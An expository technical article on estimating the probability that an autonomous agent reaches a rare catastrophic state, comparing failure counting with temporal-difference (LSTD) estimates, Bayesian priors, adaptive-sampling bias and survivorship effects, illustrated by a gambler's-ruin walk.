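# Estimating the probability of rarely visited catastrophic states from an agent's own experience

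## Catastrophe probability as a quantity an agent can estimate

Failure probability estimation is the task of working out how likely an agent is to end in disaster. An agent is any autonomous system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a driving program or a robot controller. The task is a standard part of testing such systems, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes it from finding any one example of a failure and from finding the most probable example. Neither of those tasks shows how often a system fails, which someone deciding whether to deploy it usually needs to know.

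A good agent seldom fails, so its own experience, though the natural source for estimating how often it fails, contains few failures or none.

### States, policies and episodes

A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment. For a car, it might include the car's position and speed and the positions of other traffic. In each state the agent takes an action, and its policy is the rule, possibly a random one, that picks the action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, which may be safe or catastrophic. The agent must never enter a catastrophic state, and an episode that reaches one counts as a failure. *EigenSafe* (2025), a framework for assessing robot safety, combines all states outside the allowed set into a single state that the robot cannot leave, so failure is permanent. This convention is convenient but a little crude, because it counts a scraped bumper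 and a fatal collision as the same failure.

On-policy data come from running the policy being evaluated in its ordinary environment, without altering anything. The log is the record of those runs.

Once the policy is fixed, the agent's choices and the randomness of the environment together determine P(s,s'), the probability that state s' follows state s. Treating the process as a Markov chain assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. This assumption can fail when the state omits something relevant. If the description of a car leaves out its worn brakes, for example, two moments with the same recorded state can have very different futures.

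### Failure probability as a value function

The failure probability is the chance that an episode under a fixed policy reaches a catastrophic state. It depends on the state s where the episode starts, so it is a function of that state, h(s), called the failure-probability function.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, already has methods for estimating functions of this kind. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Suppose the reward is 1 on entering a catastrophic state and 0 everywhere else. The total for an episode is then 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it does not, so the expected total is the probability of failure, and the value function is the failure-probability function. This reward only records failures, and the agent is not trained to collect it. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference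 learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) sets up the problem in this way, with a car crash as one of its illustrations.

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but an agent estimating the probability of a catastrophe must not. A discount of 1% per step would shrink a crash 100 steps ahead to about 37% of its weight, so the result would no longer be the probability of a crash.

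Different fields have different names for h. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) calls it a failure probability predictor. Chemists who simulate molecules call it the committor, the probability that a molecule reaches the product of a reaction before it returns to the starting material. *Approximating committor functions* (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, 2026) points out that the committor is also the best possible guide for importance sampling and splitting, two of the standard methods for handling rare events, although anyone who knew it exactly would not need those methods.

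The function obeys a simple rule. An episode that has not ended must take one more step, and after that step its chance of failing is the chance that belongs to the new state. Averaging over the possible next states gives the consistency equation:

h(s) = sum over next states s' of P(s,s') h(s')

with h = 1 at catastrophe and h = 0 at a safe end. The end values do real work. A function equal to one half everywhere would also satisfy the equation at every state in between, and only the fixed values at the ends rule it out.

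### A walk with a known answer

In this small example, the true answer is known, so estimates can be compared with it. The states are the numbers 0 to 6, where 0 is the safe end and 6 is the catastrophe. Every episode starts at 1. At each step the agent moves up by one with probability 0.1 and down by one with probability 0.9.

This is the gambler's-ruin problem, in which a player with a small stake bets one dollar at a time until the money is gone or has reached a target. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, and Ma (2026), in *First Step Analysis*, solve it by the same route, which starts from the consistency equation. For the walk it reads

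h(i) = 0.1 h(i+1) + 0.9 h(i−1).

Write the left side as 0.1 h(i) + 0.9 h(i) and rearrange, and the result is

h(i+1) − h(i) = 9 × (h(i) − h(i−1)).

Each gap in h between neighbouring states is nine times the gap below it. Call the lowest gap x. Since h(0) = 0, x equals h(1), the number we want. The six gaps are x, 9x, 81x, 729x, 6,561x and 59,049x, which add up to 66,430x. They must also add up to 1, because h(6) = 1. So h(1) = 1/66,430, about 1.5 in 100,000. Sigman's general formula gives the same result: (9 − 1)/(9⁶ − 1) = 8/531,440.

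Replacing 6 with a lower state k in the formula gives the probability that an episode ever reaches k, which is (9 − 1)/(9ᵏ − 1).

| State | Chance of failing from this state | Chance that an episode from 1 ever reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000015 (1 in 66,430) | 1 (the start) |
| 2 | 0.00015 (1 in 6,643) | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.0014 (1 in 730) | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.012 (1 in 81) | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.11 (1 in 9) | 0.00014 |
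| 6 | 1 | 0.000015 |

As one column rises, the other falls, and their product is 1/66,430 in every row, because a walk must pass through each state on the way to failure. The danger is easy to measure from state 5, where one visit in nine ends in catastrophe. But only one episode in 7,381 reaches that state, so most of the log comes from episodes that never do. Nine episodes in ten end at the first step, and the average episode lasts 1.25 steps by Ma's formula for the length of the game.

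Coverage is how well the data include all the likely ways of failing, or the states that lead to them. In this walk, the ways of failing are simple. A run of five steps up has probability 0.00001 and accounts for about two-thirds of all failures. In the rest, the walk slips back at least once before failing.

A plain failure signal also discards the information in near misses. An episode that climbed to 5 and came back gets the same 0 as an episode that ended at once. A score, which measures how near an episode came to catastrophe, would distinguish them. For the walk, the score can be the highest state reached. For collision avoidance, Corso and colleagues give the distance at closest approach as a common choice.

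### Two estimates from one log

The obvious estimate is the number of failed episodes divided by the total number of episodes. This counting estimate, also called the Monte Carlo estimate, depends only on how each episode ended.

Temporal difference (TD) learning learns from individual steps. It looks for values that satisfy the consistency equation, using the transitions in the log in place of the unknown P(s,s'). The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the contrast with counting using a drive home. A driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip, but 25 minutes later is stuck in a jam and expects to need another 25. Counting would not update the original forecast until the driver got home, whereas TD immediately moves it from 30 minutes towards 50 because a better-informed forecast is already available.

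In its simplest form, TD moves the value of a state slightly towards the value of the next state, once for each recorded step. Least-squares TD (LSTD) instead solves the equations for the whole batch of data at once.

Suppose the log of the walk holds three episodes:

- 1, 0
- 1, 2, 1, 0
- 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0

The three episodes contain no failures, so counting gives an estimate of 0. LSTD uses the agent's moves to form an equation for each state it visited. The agent left state 1 five times and went up twice, so h(1) = 0.4 h(2) + 0.6 h(0). It left state 2 three times and went up once, so h(2) = ⅓ h(3) + ⅔ h(1). It went down on its only visit to state 3, so h(3) = h(2). The solution is also zero for every state, because the data contain no step into state 6.

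Counting and TD differ in how much of the data they use to estimate a state's value. For state 3, counting can use only the endings of episodes that passed through 3. TD uses the values of the neighbouring states, and through them every other episode that visited those neighbours. TD can also use episodes that break off halfway, which counting cannot, because each step contributes to the TD equations. Cheng and Weare treat the length of these fragments as an adjustable parameter. With one step per fragment, the method is ordinary LSTD, and as the fragments grow to full episodes, it becomes counting. How much accuracy TD gains over counting depends heavily on which states the data cover.

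The consistency equation is also used outside reinforcement learning. *Pharos* (2026), a method for simulating rare molecular transitions, fits its committor to an equation of this type on segments of stored trajectories.

### How a small error can be a large one

Both estimates depend on which episodes happened to occur, so each could differ if the log were collected again. An estimate's bias is the difference between its average over many such logs and the true value. Its variance is its average squared distance from that average.

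Counting gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, but no single log of 1,000 episodes of the walk gives an estimate close to the true value. About 98.5% of such logs contain no failure and give an estimate of 0. Nearly all the others contain exactly one failure and give 0.001, which is 66 times too high. TD estimates can have some bias because they build on other estimates.

The error in an estimate also needs to be measured relative to the true probability, because the absolute error can be small even when the estimate is far off. Suppose the true failure probability of the walk is 0.000015 and a tester estimates 0.015. The absolute error is about 1.5 percentage points, which would be excellent for most purposes, but the estimate is a thousand times too high. Over a million episodes, the tester would expect 15,000 catastrophes, and about 15 would occur. An estimate of 0.000000015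 has a smaller absolute error, below 0.00002, but it is a thousand times too low, which is more dangerous because it understates the risk.

The appropriate measure for tiny probabilities is therefore the relative error, which is the error divided by the true probability. However, it penalizes overestimates more heavily than underestimates. In the example, the overestimate by a factor of 1,000 has a relative error of 999, while the underestimate by the same factor has one of 0.999, and no underestimate's relative error can exceed 1. Uesato and colleagues treat the two directions equally by requiring accuracy up to a factor ρ, meaning that the estimate should lie between p/ρ and pρ with some stated high probability, where p is the true value. An estimate of zero is outside this range for every ρ.

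In one example, a car company judges that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, so the car is worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one such accident per 10⁸ miles. An estimate accurate to within one in a million per mile is too coarse for this decision, because it could not distinguish a car ten times safer than the limit from one a hundred times more dangerous.

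### What the tester can control

How a tester can improve a poor estimate depends on their access to the environment. Often they have only a log of past runs, such as the records of vehicles already on the road. They can then choose how to analyse the data but cannot collect more to capture events missing from the log.

A simulator that the tester can restart from chosen states is much more useful. In the walk, the tester could start the agent at 5 and run it under the ordinary rules, instead of waiting about 7,381 episodes for one to get there. Corso and colleagues note in their survey that starting from a predefined state can be hard to arrange, and many simulators can only reset to the beginning and step forward. Those simulators only produce a longer log of the same sort, though it takes little effort to collect.

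In the remaining case, the tester has a simulator and can alter its random events. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a driving policy in which the tester controlled a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. In the walk, the tester could raise the chance of an upward step from 0.1 to 0.5. Failures then become common, but their raw frequency is that of the altered walk, so the tester must know the original probabilities to correct for the change.

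In the setting that Uesato and colleagues study, the experimenter chooses an episode's starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the initial posture of a humanoid robot, but cannot control the randomness that follows. This partial control is enough for only some of the remedies.

Importance sampling draws runs from a proposal, an altered distribution under which failures are common. It multiplies each failure by its importance weight, which is the run's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. The cross-entropy method searches for a good proposal in rounds, shifting it towards the highest-scoring runs each time until failures are frequent. Splitting usually keeps the original distribution and restarts copies of the runs that have come closest to catastrophe. The tester can then estimate the probability of reaching each stage given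 the one before, and multiply these to get the probability of catastrophe.

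## What counting failures can and cannot show

The counting estimate from N episodes is the average of N numbers, each of them 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the episodes are independent and each fails with probability p, one such number has variance p(1−p), and the average of N of them has variance p(1−p)/N. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Dividing it by p gives the relative standard error:

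√((1−p)/(pN))

For small p, the relative standard error is close to 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of failures. Accuracy therefore depends on how many failures the log contains, regardless of how many episodes it took to collect them. With 100 expected failures, the relative standard error is 10%, and halving it to 5% takes 400.

To estimate a failure probability p with a relative standard error of e, the tester needs N = (1−p)/(pe²) episodes. Corso and colleagues calculate that a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ and an error of 10% require 10¹¹ episodes. A simulator running a thousand episodes per second would need about three years to finish them. The example walk needs about 6.6 million episodes for the same accuracy. With 10,000 episodes, the relative standard error of its estimate is 258%.

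Even 10% is only a typical error. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, to find how many runs guarantee a given accuracy with a given confidence. To be within 10% of the truth with 95% confidence, the inequality requires 2,000 expected failures, or 133 million episodes of the walk. That is more than necessary, because with so many failures the count follows a bell curve quite closely. Using that approximation, about 384 expected failures are enough, but they still require some 25 million episodes.

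### Why the usual estimate is too low

A tester with 1,000 episodes of the walk almost always gets an estimate of zero, and ten times as many episodes do not help much. The expected number of failures is then 0.15, and the possible results are these:

| Failures in the log | Chance | Estimate compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | zero |
| 1 | 13% | 6.6 times too high |
| 2 or more | 1% | at least 13 times too high |

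The estimates are correct on average only because the overestimates from the few logs with a failure offset the underestimates from the many logs without one. A tester normally has a single log, which most likely contains no failure.

The chance of seeing no failures in N episodes is about e^(−pN), which is above one half whenever pN is below 0.69. For the walk, this is true of any log shorter than about 46,000 episodes. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives a milder example, in which an event has probability 0.005 and the chance of an estimate of exactly zero after 1,000 trials is only 0.0067. The walk would need about 332,000 episodes for an estimate of zero to be that unlikely.

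The skew persists even after failures begin to appear. In 66,430 episodes of the walk, the tester should expect one failure. About 37% of such logs contain none and lead to an underestimate, another 37% contain one and give almost exactly the right answer, and 26% contain two or more and lead to an overestimate.

Since p is unknown, testers usually calculate the standard error by substituting the estimate for p. If the log contains no failures, the estimate is zero and so is the calculated standard error, so the tester has no warning that the estimate is uncertain. LSTD would not help, since it also gives an estimate of zero for such a log.

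### An upper bound from a clean record

A tester who has seen no failures can still estimate how large p, the probability of failure per episode, might plausibly be. The probability that N independent episodes all end safely is (1−p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a value very close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any larger, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been above 95%. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three.

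For 10,000 clean episodes of the walk, the bound is 3 in 10,000, about twenty times the true probability. The bound is valid but makes a poor estimate. Drug regulators use the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety practice, describes how their guidance applies it to side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale, which can assign such an effect a higher frequency than it really has.

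The rule can also reject agents that meet the required standard. Suppose a regulator requires a failure probability below 1 in 50,000. The walk qualifies, since its true failure probability is 1 in 66,430. But to prove this, it must complete 150,000 episodes without a failure, which it would do only about one time in ten. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* has a similar case, in which 299 event-free trials establish that an event's probability is below 1%. An event with a true probability of 0.5% would pass this test only 22% of the time. The same arithmetic explains why the mileages quoted for proving a car safe are so large.

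### What a prior adds

Bayesian inference can give a nonzero estimate of p from a record with no failures. The tester starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each value of p seemed before the test. The tester then multiplies the prior by the probability of the log under each value and rescales the result to get the posterior, which expresses how plausible each value is after the test.

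The simplest prior is flat, with every value of the catastrophe probability p between 0 and 1 equally plausible. After N episodes without a catastrophe, its posterior mean is 1/(N+2), a formula that goes back to Laplace, and its 95% upper limit is almost the same as the rule of three. D'Agostini thinks this prior is a bad choice for rare events, as he explains in *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples*. After 50 trials without an event, it gives a 95% upper limit of 0.057, which looks cautious, but it also gives even odds that p is above 0.013, which a physicist searching for a very rare process would be embarrassed to claim.

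D'Agostini suggests instead treating every order of magnitude as equally plausible, between limits that the scientist has to choose. Statisticians also often use the Jeffreys prior, which amounts to adding half a failure to the count and one to the number of episodes. For 10,000 clean episodes of the walk, the priors give these answers:

| Prior | Posterior mean | Posterior median |
|---|---|---|
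| Flat from 0 to 1 | 0.0001 (6.6 times the truth) | 0.00007 (4.6 times) |
| Jeffreys | 0.00005 (3.3 times) | 0.00002 (1.5 times) |
| Equal weight per order of magnitude, from 10⁻⁶ up | 0.000025 (1.6 times) | 0.000008 (about half) |
| Equal weight per order of magnitude, from 10⁻⁹ up | 0.000009 (0.6 times) | 0.0000002 (about 1/63) |

The last two rows differ only in the smallest value of p that the tester considered, but their medians differ by a factor of more than thirty. The log provides little evidence about which is better, because ten thousand clean episodes have a probability of 99% if p is one in a million and 99.999% if it is one in a billion. The same log is strong evidence against large values of p. If p were one in a thousand, the chance of a clean log would be about 1 in 22,000.

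So a prior helps to the extent that the tester has grounds for it, such as an analysis of the code or a record from a similar system. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how much more testing is needed when those grounds are thin. They consider software that acts only on demand, like the protection system of a nuclear plant. Under a flat prior, 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99% confidence that the software will handle the next 46. They then keep only the probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of p, and take the worst case among all priors that match those three probabilities. The requirement rises to between 39,294 and 46,861 demands, depending on the boundaries between the ranges.

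Those figures, like the rule of three, assume independent trials with the same p in each. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work in which small departures from this assumption changed the conclusions considerably. For example, if an agent's 10,000 episodes consist of 100 runs on each of 100 tracks, and the track alone determines whether the agent crashes, the tester has only 100 independent trials, so the upper bound is 3 in 100.

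### When the agent stops going back

An agent that learns as it acts creates a further problem, because its experience affects what it does next, and therefore what enters the log. It tends to return to what has gone well and avoid what has harmed it.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, studies the resulting error, which psychologists call the hot stove effect. A learner who overrates an option after early good luck keeps choosing it and finds out the truth, but one who underrates it after early bad luck chooses it less, so the mistake survives. In Denrell's example, the true average payoff is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. A learner whose first two tries average +1 can expect a final average of 1/6, while one whose first two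 average −1 can expect −2/3. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and about 59% end up below zero, even though they all average correctly.

Careful Bayesian updating doesn't entirely remove the effect either. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners are right on average, but that most still end up undervaluing the option if payoffs and prior both follow bell curves.

If an agent undervalues an option, it overstates the option's chance of going wrong. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the average reward recorded for each option is too low, or at best correct, under a broad class of learning rules that includes several standard ones. They also give an exact formula for a learner that tries two options once each and then repeats the one that did better, choosing the first if they tie. If both options fail 10% of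 the time, the formula gives an average recorded failure rate of 14% for the first option.

For rare failures, a cautious agent's log errs on the safe side only on average. Suppose a shortcut goes wrong one time in a hundred, in a way the agent survives, and the agent gives it up at the first mishap or after 50 tries. Across many such agents, the recorded failure rate averages about 4%, four times the true rate. Yet 60% of them never have a mishap, so their estimate is zero. The rest overestimate the danger and never find out, because they have stopped using the shortcut.

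The estimates also become outdated as the agent learns. An agent that avoided a steep path early in training may since have become much better or worse at climbing, so its old record of the path may not reflect its current ability. The tester can address this directly by freezing the policy and collecting a new log. This removes the bias from avoidance, but the tester still needs the sample sizes worked out above, and a policy that avoids the path will also produce few visits to it in the new log.

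People who run the tests can push the error the other way. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) separates three choices that can depend on the results so far: which option to try next, when to stop, and which option to report on. Favouring good results when choosing what to try next makes the average recorded reward too low, but favouring them when choosing when to stop or what to report on makes it too high, so the net error can go in either direction. It is easy to report selectively by mistake when failures are rare. Suppose a developer tests ten agents for 100 episodes each, and each has a true failure probability of 1% per episode. The chance that at least one agent has no failures is about 99%, and the developer will probably want to deploy that agent.

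### Records that only survivors keep

Some failures destroy the agent and its record. People disagree about whether this distorts what a survivor can learn from its own past, and most of the debate has been about natural disasters that could have wiped out humanity.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that the distortion can be severe. Let P be the chance that some disaster, such as an enormous volcanic eruption, happens in a given period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among histories in which humanity survives the period, the disaster appears with probability PQ/(1−P+PQ). If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 1/11. The true chance is 5.5 times as high, and they conclude that people who rely on the record will underestimate the risk. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. They say we should have no confidence in estimates based on history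 for disasters that nobody could survive.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence, because long survival is itself a reason to think that disasters are rare. With the same numbers, humanity would have about a 0.25% chance of surviving ten periods if P were one half, but about a 43% chance if P were 1/11. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of nearly 170. Survivors should expect to find fewer disasters in their past than P alone would suggest, but Thomas shows that this effect and the evidence from survival cancel out, so the observed frequency remains a fair guide to P when the record is long.

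In one of his comparisons, Jacob flips a coin many times to estimate its chance of heads, with a dog nearby that sometimes barks at heads. The dog stays silent throughout. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the silence tells him nothing more about the coin, because the chance of a bark depends only on how many heads there were. Heads stand for eruptions, and barks for fatal eruptions.

The remaining dispute is about what people should infer from the mere fact that they exist, and Thomas expects some readers to reject his view. A tester can mostly avoid this question, because the tester would be there whether or not the agent failed, like the Martian in another of Thomas's cases who studies eruptions on Earth and would have been there whatever happened to the Earthlings. What the tester can infer depends on how the logs were collected. If the tester picks one agent in advance and it survives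 10,000 episodes, the rule of three applies as usual, even if any failure would have destroyed the log. If the tester sends out a thousand agents and reads only the logs that come back, the failure rate in those logs is zero for any p, and the number of returned logs is the only evidence of how many agents were lost.

Near misses in the recovered logs are still informative if most near misses are survivable. In the walk, eight out of nine climbs to state 5 end safely, so logs from safe episodes alone would understate the frequency of such climbs by only about 11%. With Ćirković's survival probability Q of 0.1, they would omit nine out of ten.

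Engineers can produce a survivors' record without losing any data. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) notes that they normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the old failure data obsolete, so the current version always has a clean record. Salako and Muhammad cite an older finding by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to count the failure and assume the repair changed nothing. Under the flat prior, one failure then raises the number of demands required from 4,602 to 9,229.

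## Temporal difference estimates: when they beat counting

LSTD does no better than counting when the log contains no failures. But it can estimate the walk's failure probability of 1 in 66,430 from 10,000 steps if those steps start in the right places.

### From single steps to a small probability

As with the earlier log of three episodes, the tester estimates P(i,j) by the fraction of recorded departures from state i that led to state j, then solves the consistency equation for all the states at once. In matrix form the equation is

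(I − P̂)h = b

where I is the identity matrix, P̂ holds the estimated probabilities of moving between states that do not end the episode, and b(i) is the estimated probability of stepping from i straight into catastrophe.

For the walk, the solution is short enough to write out. Let rᵢ be the number of recorded steps down from state i divided by the number of steps up. Each gap in h is then rᵢ times the gap below it, and the argument that gave 1/66,430 now gives

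h(1) = 1/(1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₂r₃ + r₁r₂r₃r₄ + r₁r₂r₃r₄r₅).

Suppose the tester places the agent 2,000 times in each of states 1 to 5 and lets it take one step each time. The agent might step upward 210, 190, 205, 188 and 202 times, respectively. The formula then gives 1 in 68,651, which is 3% below the true probability, although no run lasted longer than one step. The small probability comes from multiplying five ratios, each of which the tester can measure well from about 200 upward steps. The data include 202 catastrophes, which are the steps from state 5 to state 6, and the tester could not use the method without observing that last step.

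With 10,000 steps, each ratio has a relative standard error of about 7.5%, and the five errors combine to give h(1) a relative standard error of about 16%. Counting would need 2.5 million episodes, or 3.1 million steps, to be as accurate.

### Why ordinary episodes give no advantage

Every episode of the walk in the agent's own log starts at state 1, so LSTD gives exactly the same estimate for state 1 as counting, however long the log is.

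This follows from adding up the changes in value over every step in the log, using the LSTD solution. That solution sets each state's value equal to the average of the values that followed it, so the changes over all departures from a given state sum to zero, and so does the grand total. The changes within one episode also add up to the value at its end minus the value at its start, which is 1 − h(1) for a failure and −h(1) for a safe episode. With F failures in N episodes, the grand total is F − N × h(1). Since this must be zero, h(1) = F/N.

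The argument works in any environment if the tester keeps a separate value for each state, starts every episode in the same state and runs each one to its end. It also explains why LSTD returns zero if and only if counting does.

The table compares running 8,000 ordinary episodes of the walk with taking 2,000 single steps from each state. Each method uses about 10,000 steps.

| State | Departures in ordinary episodes | Share of squared error | Departures with equal starts | Share of squared error |
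|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,889 | under 0.1% | 2,000 | 21% |
| 2 | 988 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 21% |
| 3 | 110 | 1% | 2,000 | 21% |
| 4 | 12 | 11% | 2,000 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 88% | 2,000 | 17% |
| Relative standard error | 288% | | 16% | |

Ordinary episodes spend nearly nine-tenths of their steps at state 1, where the tester already knows enough, and about one step at state 5, where most of the error arises. Collecting 2,000 departures from state 5 this way would take 13 million episodes.

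*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) gives a more general account of when TD helps. In its example, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page that all lead to the same checkout page. Counting evaluates each version using only the purchases of the people who saw it. TD uses the visitors to all 100 versions to estimate the chance of a sale at the checkout, then multiplies this by the fraction of each version's visitors who reach the checkout.

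"On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning" proves that, as the log grows, the ratio of TD's mean squared error to counting's for a state s approaches the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. This coefficient is a weighted average, across states, of the share of each state's visits that come after a visit to s. States get more weight if episodes often visit them after s, or if the next step from them changes the value a lot. A small coefficient means that TD can learn from many episodes that counting doesn't use.

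When every episode of the walk starts at 1, every visit to any state comes after a visit to 1, so the coefficient for state 1 is exactly 1 and TD has no advantage over counting. If the episodes started equally often at each of states 1 to 5, the coefficient would be about 1/730. Cheikhi and Russo's tests also show that TD's advantage depends on the environment's structure. In an environment with 120 layers of five states, TD's squared error was about a fifth of counting's. In another, as they made different paths meet later, TD's advantage shrank until the two estimates were identical.

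TD should do no worse than counting in the long run. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, analyse a version of TD that draws fresh samples from every state in each round. They prove that its variance eventually settles at or below that of counting. The two variances can be equal when all the samples from a state lead to the same next state, because TD then has no separate estimates to average.

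### An argument that TD should fail too

Cheng and Weare begin with a standard result about linear systems, which suggests that LSTD needs about as much data as counting even when the starting states are well spread.

The condition number of a linear system measures how much, at worst, solving the system can magnify errors in its coefficients. Let the lag time τ be the number of steps between the start and end of each recorded fragment, and let T be the time the agent takes to reach a safe end or a catastrophe. Cheng and Weare prove that one of the two factors in the condition number is at least the average of T divided by τ, for an agent that has been running for a long time. If episodes last a million steps and fragments last one, this factor is at least a million. The other factor could be small enough to compensate, but in their test problem it is not.

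The tester then appears to need either extremely many short fragments to make up for the magnification, or fragments nearly as long as full episodes to avoid it.

Cheng and Weare answer that sampling does not produce the worst possible errors. The standard result allows for any pattern of errors, including a positive probability for an impossible jump from safety straight to catastrophe. In the walk, assigning a probability of 0.001 to a jump from 1 to 6 would make h(1) about 75 times too high. But LSTD estimates each transition probability by a frequency, whose variance is at most the true probability divided by the number of samples, so its errors are small for rare transitions and zero for impossible ones.

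### The bound on relative variance

Their first theorem is a central limit theorem. Suppose the tester collects M independent fragments, and a fraction μ(k) of them start in state k on average. As M grows, the error in the estimate of h(i), multiplied by √M, approaches a bell curve with mean zero. For one-step fragments its variance is

σ²(i) = sum over states k of G(i,k)² V(k)/μ(k)

where G(i,k) is the expected number of visits to k in an episode that starts at i, and V(k) is the variance of h after one step from k. A state adds a lot to the error if the agent often passes through it, if the next step from it matters, and if few fragments start there.

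Cheng and Weare then bound the relative variance:

σ²(i)/h(i)² ≤ sum over pairs k ≠ ℓ of P(k,ℓ)/(μ(k) Q(k,ℓ)²)

Here Q(k,ℓ) is the chance that an agent leaving k reaches ℓ before it returns to k or ends the episode somewhere else. The bound contains neither the condition number nor the episode length, and a tiny h(i) does not by itself make it larger. For the walk with 2,000 steps from each state, the bound on the relative standard error is 16.7%, and the actual value is 16.3%.

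Their second theorem describes how the error grows with the number of states n. It has three assumptions, whose constants must stay the same as n increases:

- Fragments start in every state often enough. Each state's share of the starts is at least α/n for some constant α, so no state has less than a fixed fraction of an equal share.
- Likely moves connect the states. If the tester keeps only the transitions with probability at least c, the agent can still get from any state to any other, including the ends.
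- Long jumps are very rare. If getting from i to j takes d likely moves, the probability of doing it within one fragment is at most Ce^(−βd²), for constants C and β.

Under these assumptions, the relative variance for a failure probability is at most

(C/α) e^((log c)²/β) n³.

An agent can get from k to ℓ by d likely moves, so Q(k,ℓ) is at least cᵈ. As d increases, cᵈ shrinks more slowly than the probability of a direct jump, so no term in the earlier bound becomes too large. There are about n² pairs of states, and the requirement on starting states adds another factor of n. For counting, by contrast, the relative variance can grow exponentially with n.

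Temporal difference estimates do even better than n³ on the walk, because the agent can only move to neighbouring states. If the catastrophe is at state 11 instead of 6, the failure probability falls to 1 in 3.9 billion, but 2,000 steps from each of the ten states still give a relative standard error of about 23%. Counting would need 72 billion episodes to match that.

These results are weaker than they sound for large problems, because both the constant and the number of states can be enormous. With β = 1, the exponential factor in the constant is about 200 if c is 0.1 but over a billion if c is 0.01. A description made of 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and the cube of a million is 10¹⁸. Cheng and Weare prove their results for a method that keeps a separate value for every state, and leave extensions to future work.

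### Tests with 20, 40 and 80 states

Their experiments use a chain of n states, in which the agent can stay put or move to a neighbour. The agent tends to stay for long periods near either end or near the middle, and the time it takes to escape the middle grows exponentially with n. But from any state between the ends, the agent has at least a 13% chance of moving to each neighbour, so the likely moves connect the whole chain. The tester wants to estimate the chance of reaching state n before state 1, which can be exponentially small for starts near state 1.

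When fragments were one step long and started evenly across the states between the ends, LSTD's relative variance grew more slowly than n³ as n went from 20 to 40 to 80, while counting's grew exponentially. The theory describes very large samples, so Cheng and Weare also ran LSTD on samples of 10n³ fragments, repeating this 30,000 times for each n. The errors agreed well with the theory. They found the same contrast between LSTD and counting when estimating the average time to reach either end.

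The lag time also matters. In a version of the chain with 40 states and moves only a fifth as likely, the relative variance was lowest with fragments of about 30 steps. A single step provides little information because the agent usually stays where it is, while very long fragments reduce LSTD to counting. This comparison holds the number of fragments fixed, so the 30-step fragments use up to 30 times as many steps. The result is therefore consistent with Pan and Schölkopf, who prove that, for the same number of steps, several rounds of short updates have no more variance than one round of long updates.

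### When the starts follow the agent's own habits

The good results depend on starting states that are spread evenly, which an agent's own log does not provide. Cheng and Weare repeated the experiment with starting states drawn from the chain's long-run distribution, the share of time the agent spends in each state. Cutting one long log into short fragments produces roughly this distribution of starting states.

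LSTD's relative variance now grew exponentially with n. At n = 80, even with 5.12 million fragments, the equations usually had no unique solution, so LSTD gave no estimate.

The long-run distribution explains the failure. To move between the states where it spends most of its time, the agent has to cross states in which it spends very little. At n = 20 the most common state between the ends is about 19 times as common as the rarest, but at n = 80 it is about 280,000 times as common. Only one or two of the 5.12 million fragments would be expected to start in the rarest state, and the agent might not leave that state in any of them. This violates the assumption about starting states, so the n³ bound does not apply.

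Cheng and Weare drew the starting states independently, and they expect somewhat different results for fragments cut from a single long run. But rare states would still be rare in those fragments, so this result is at least as relevant as the favourable one for a tester who has only a log.

A tester with a simulator that can restart from any state can avoid the problem by choosing even starts.

### Bias from solving estimated equations

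LSTD can be biased even though its estimates of the transition probabilities are not, because its solution is a nonlinear function of those estimates. In *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) derive approximate formulas for the bias and variance from the number of recorded transitions. The two are similar in size and usually much smaller than 1, so the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is typically much larger than the bias. Mannor and colleagues conclude that correcting the bias is not worthwhile. With 2,000 steps from each state of the walk, the bias is about 0.2% of the true value, compared with a standard error of 16%.

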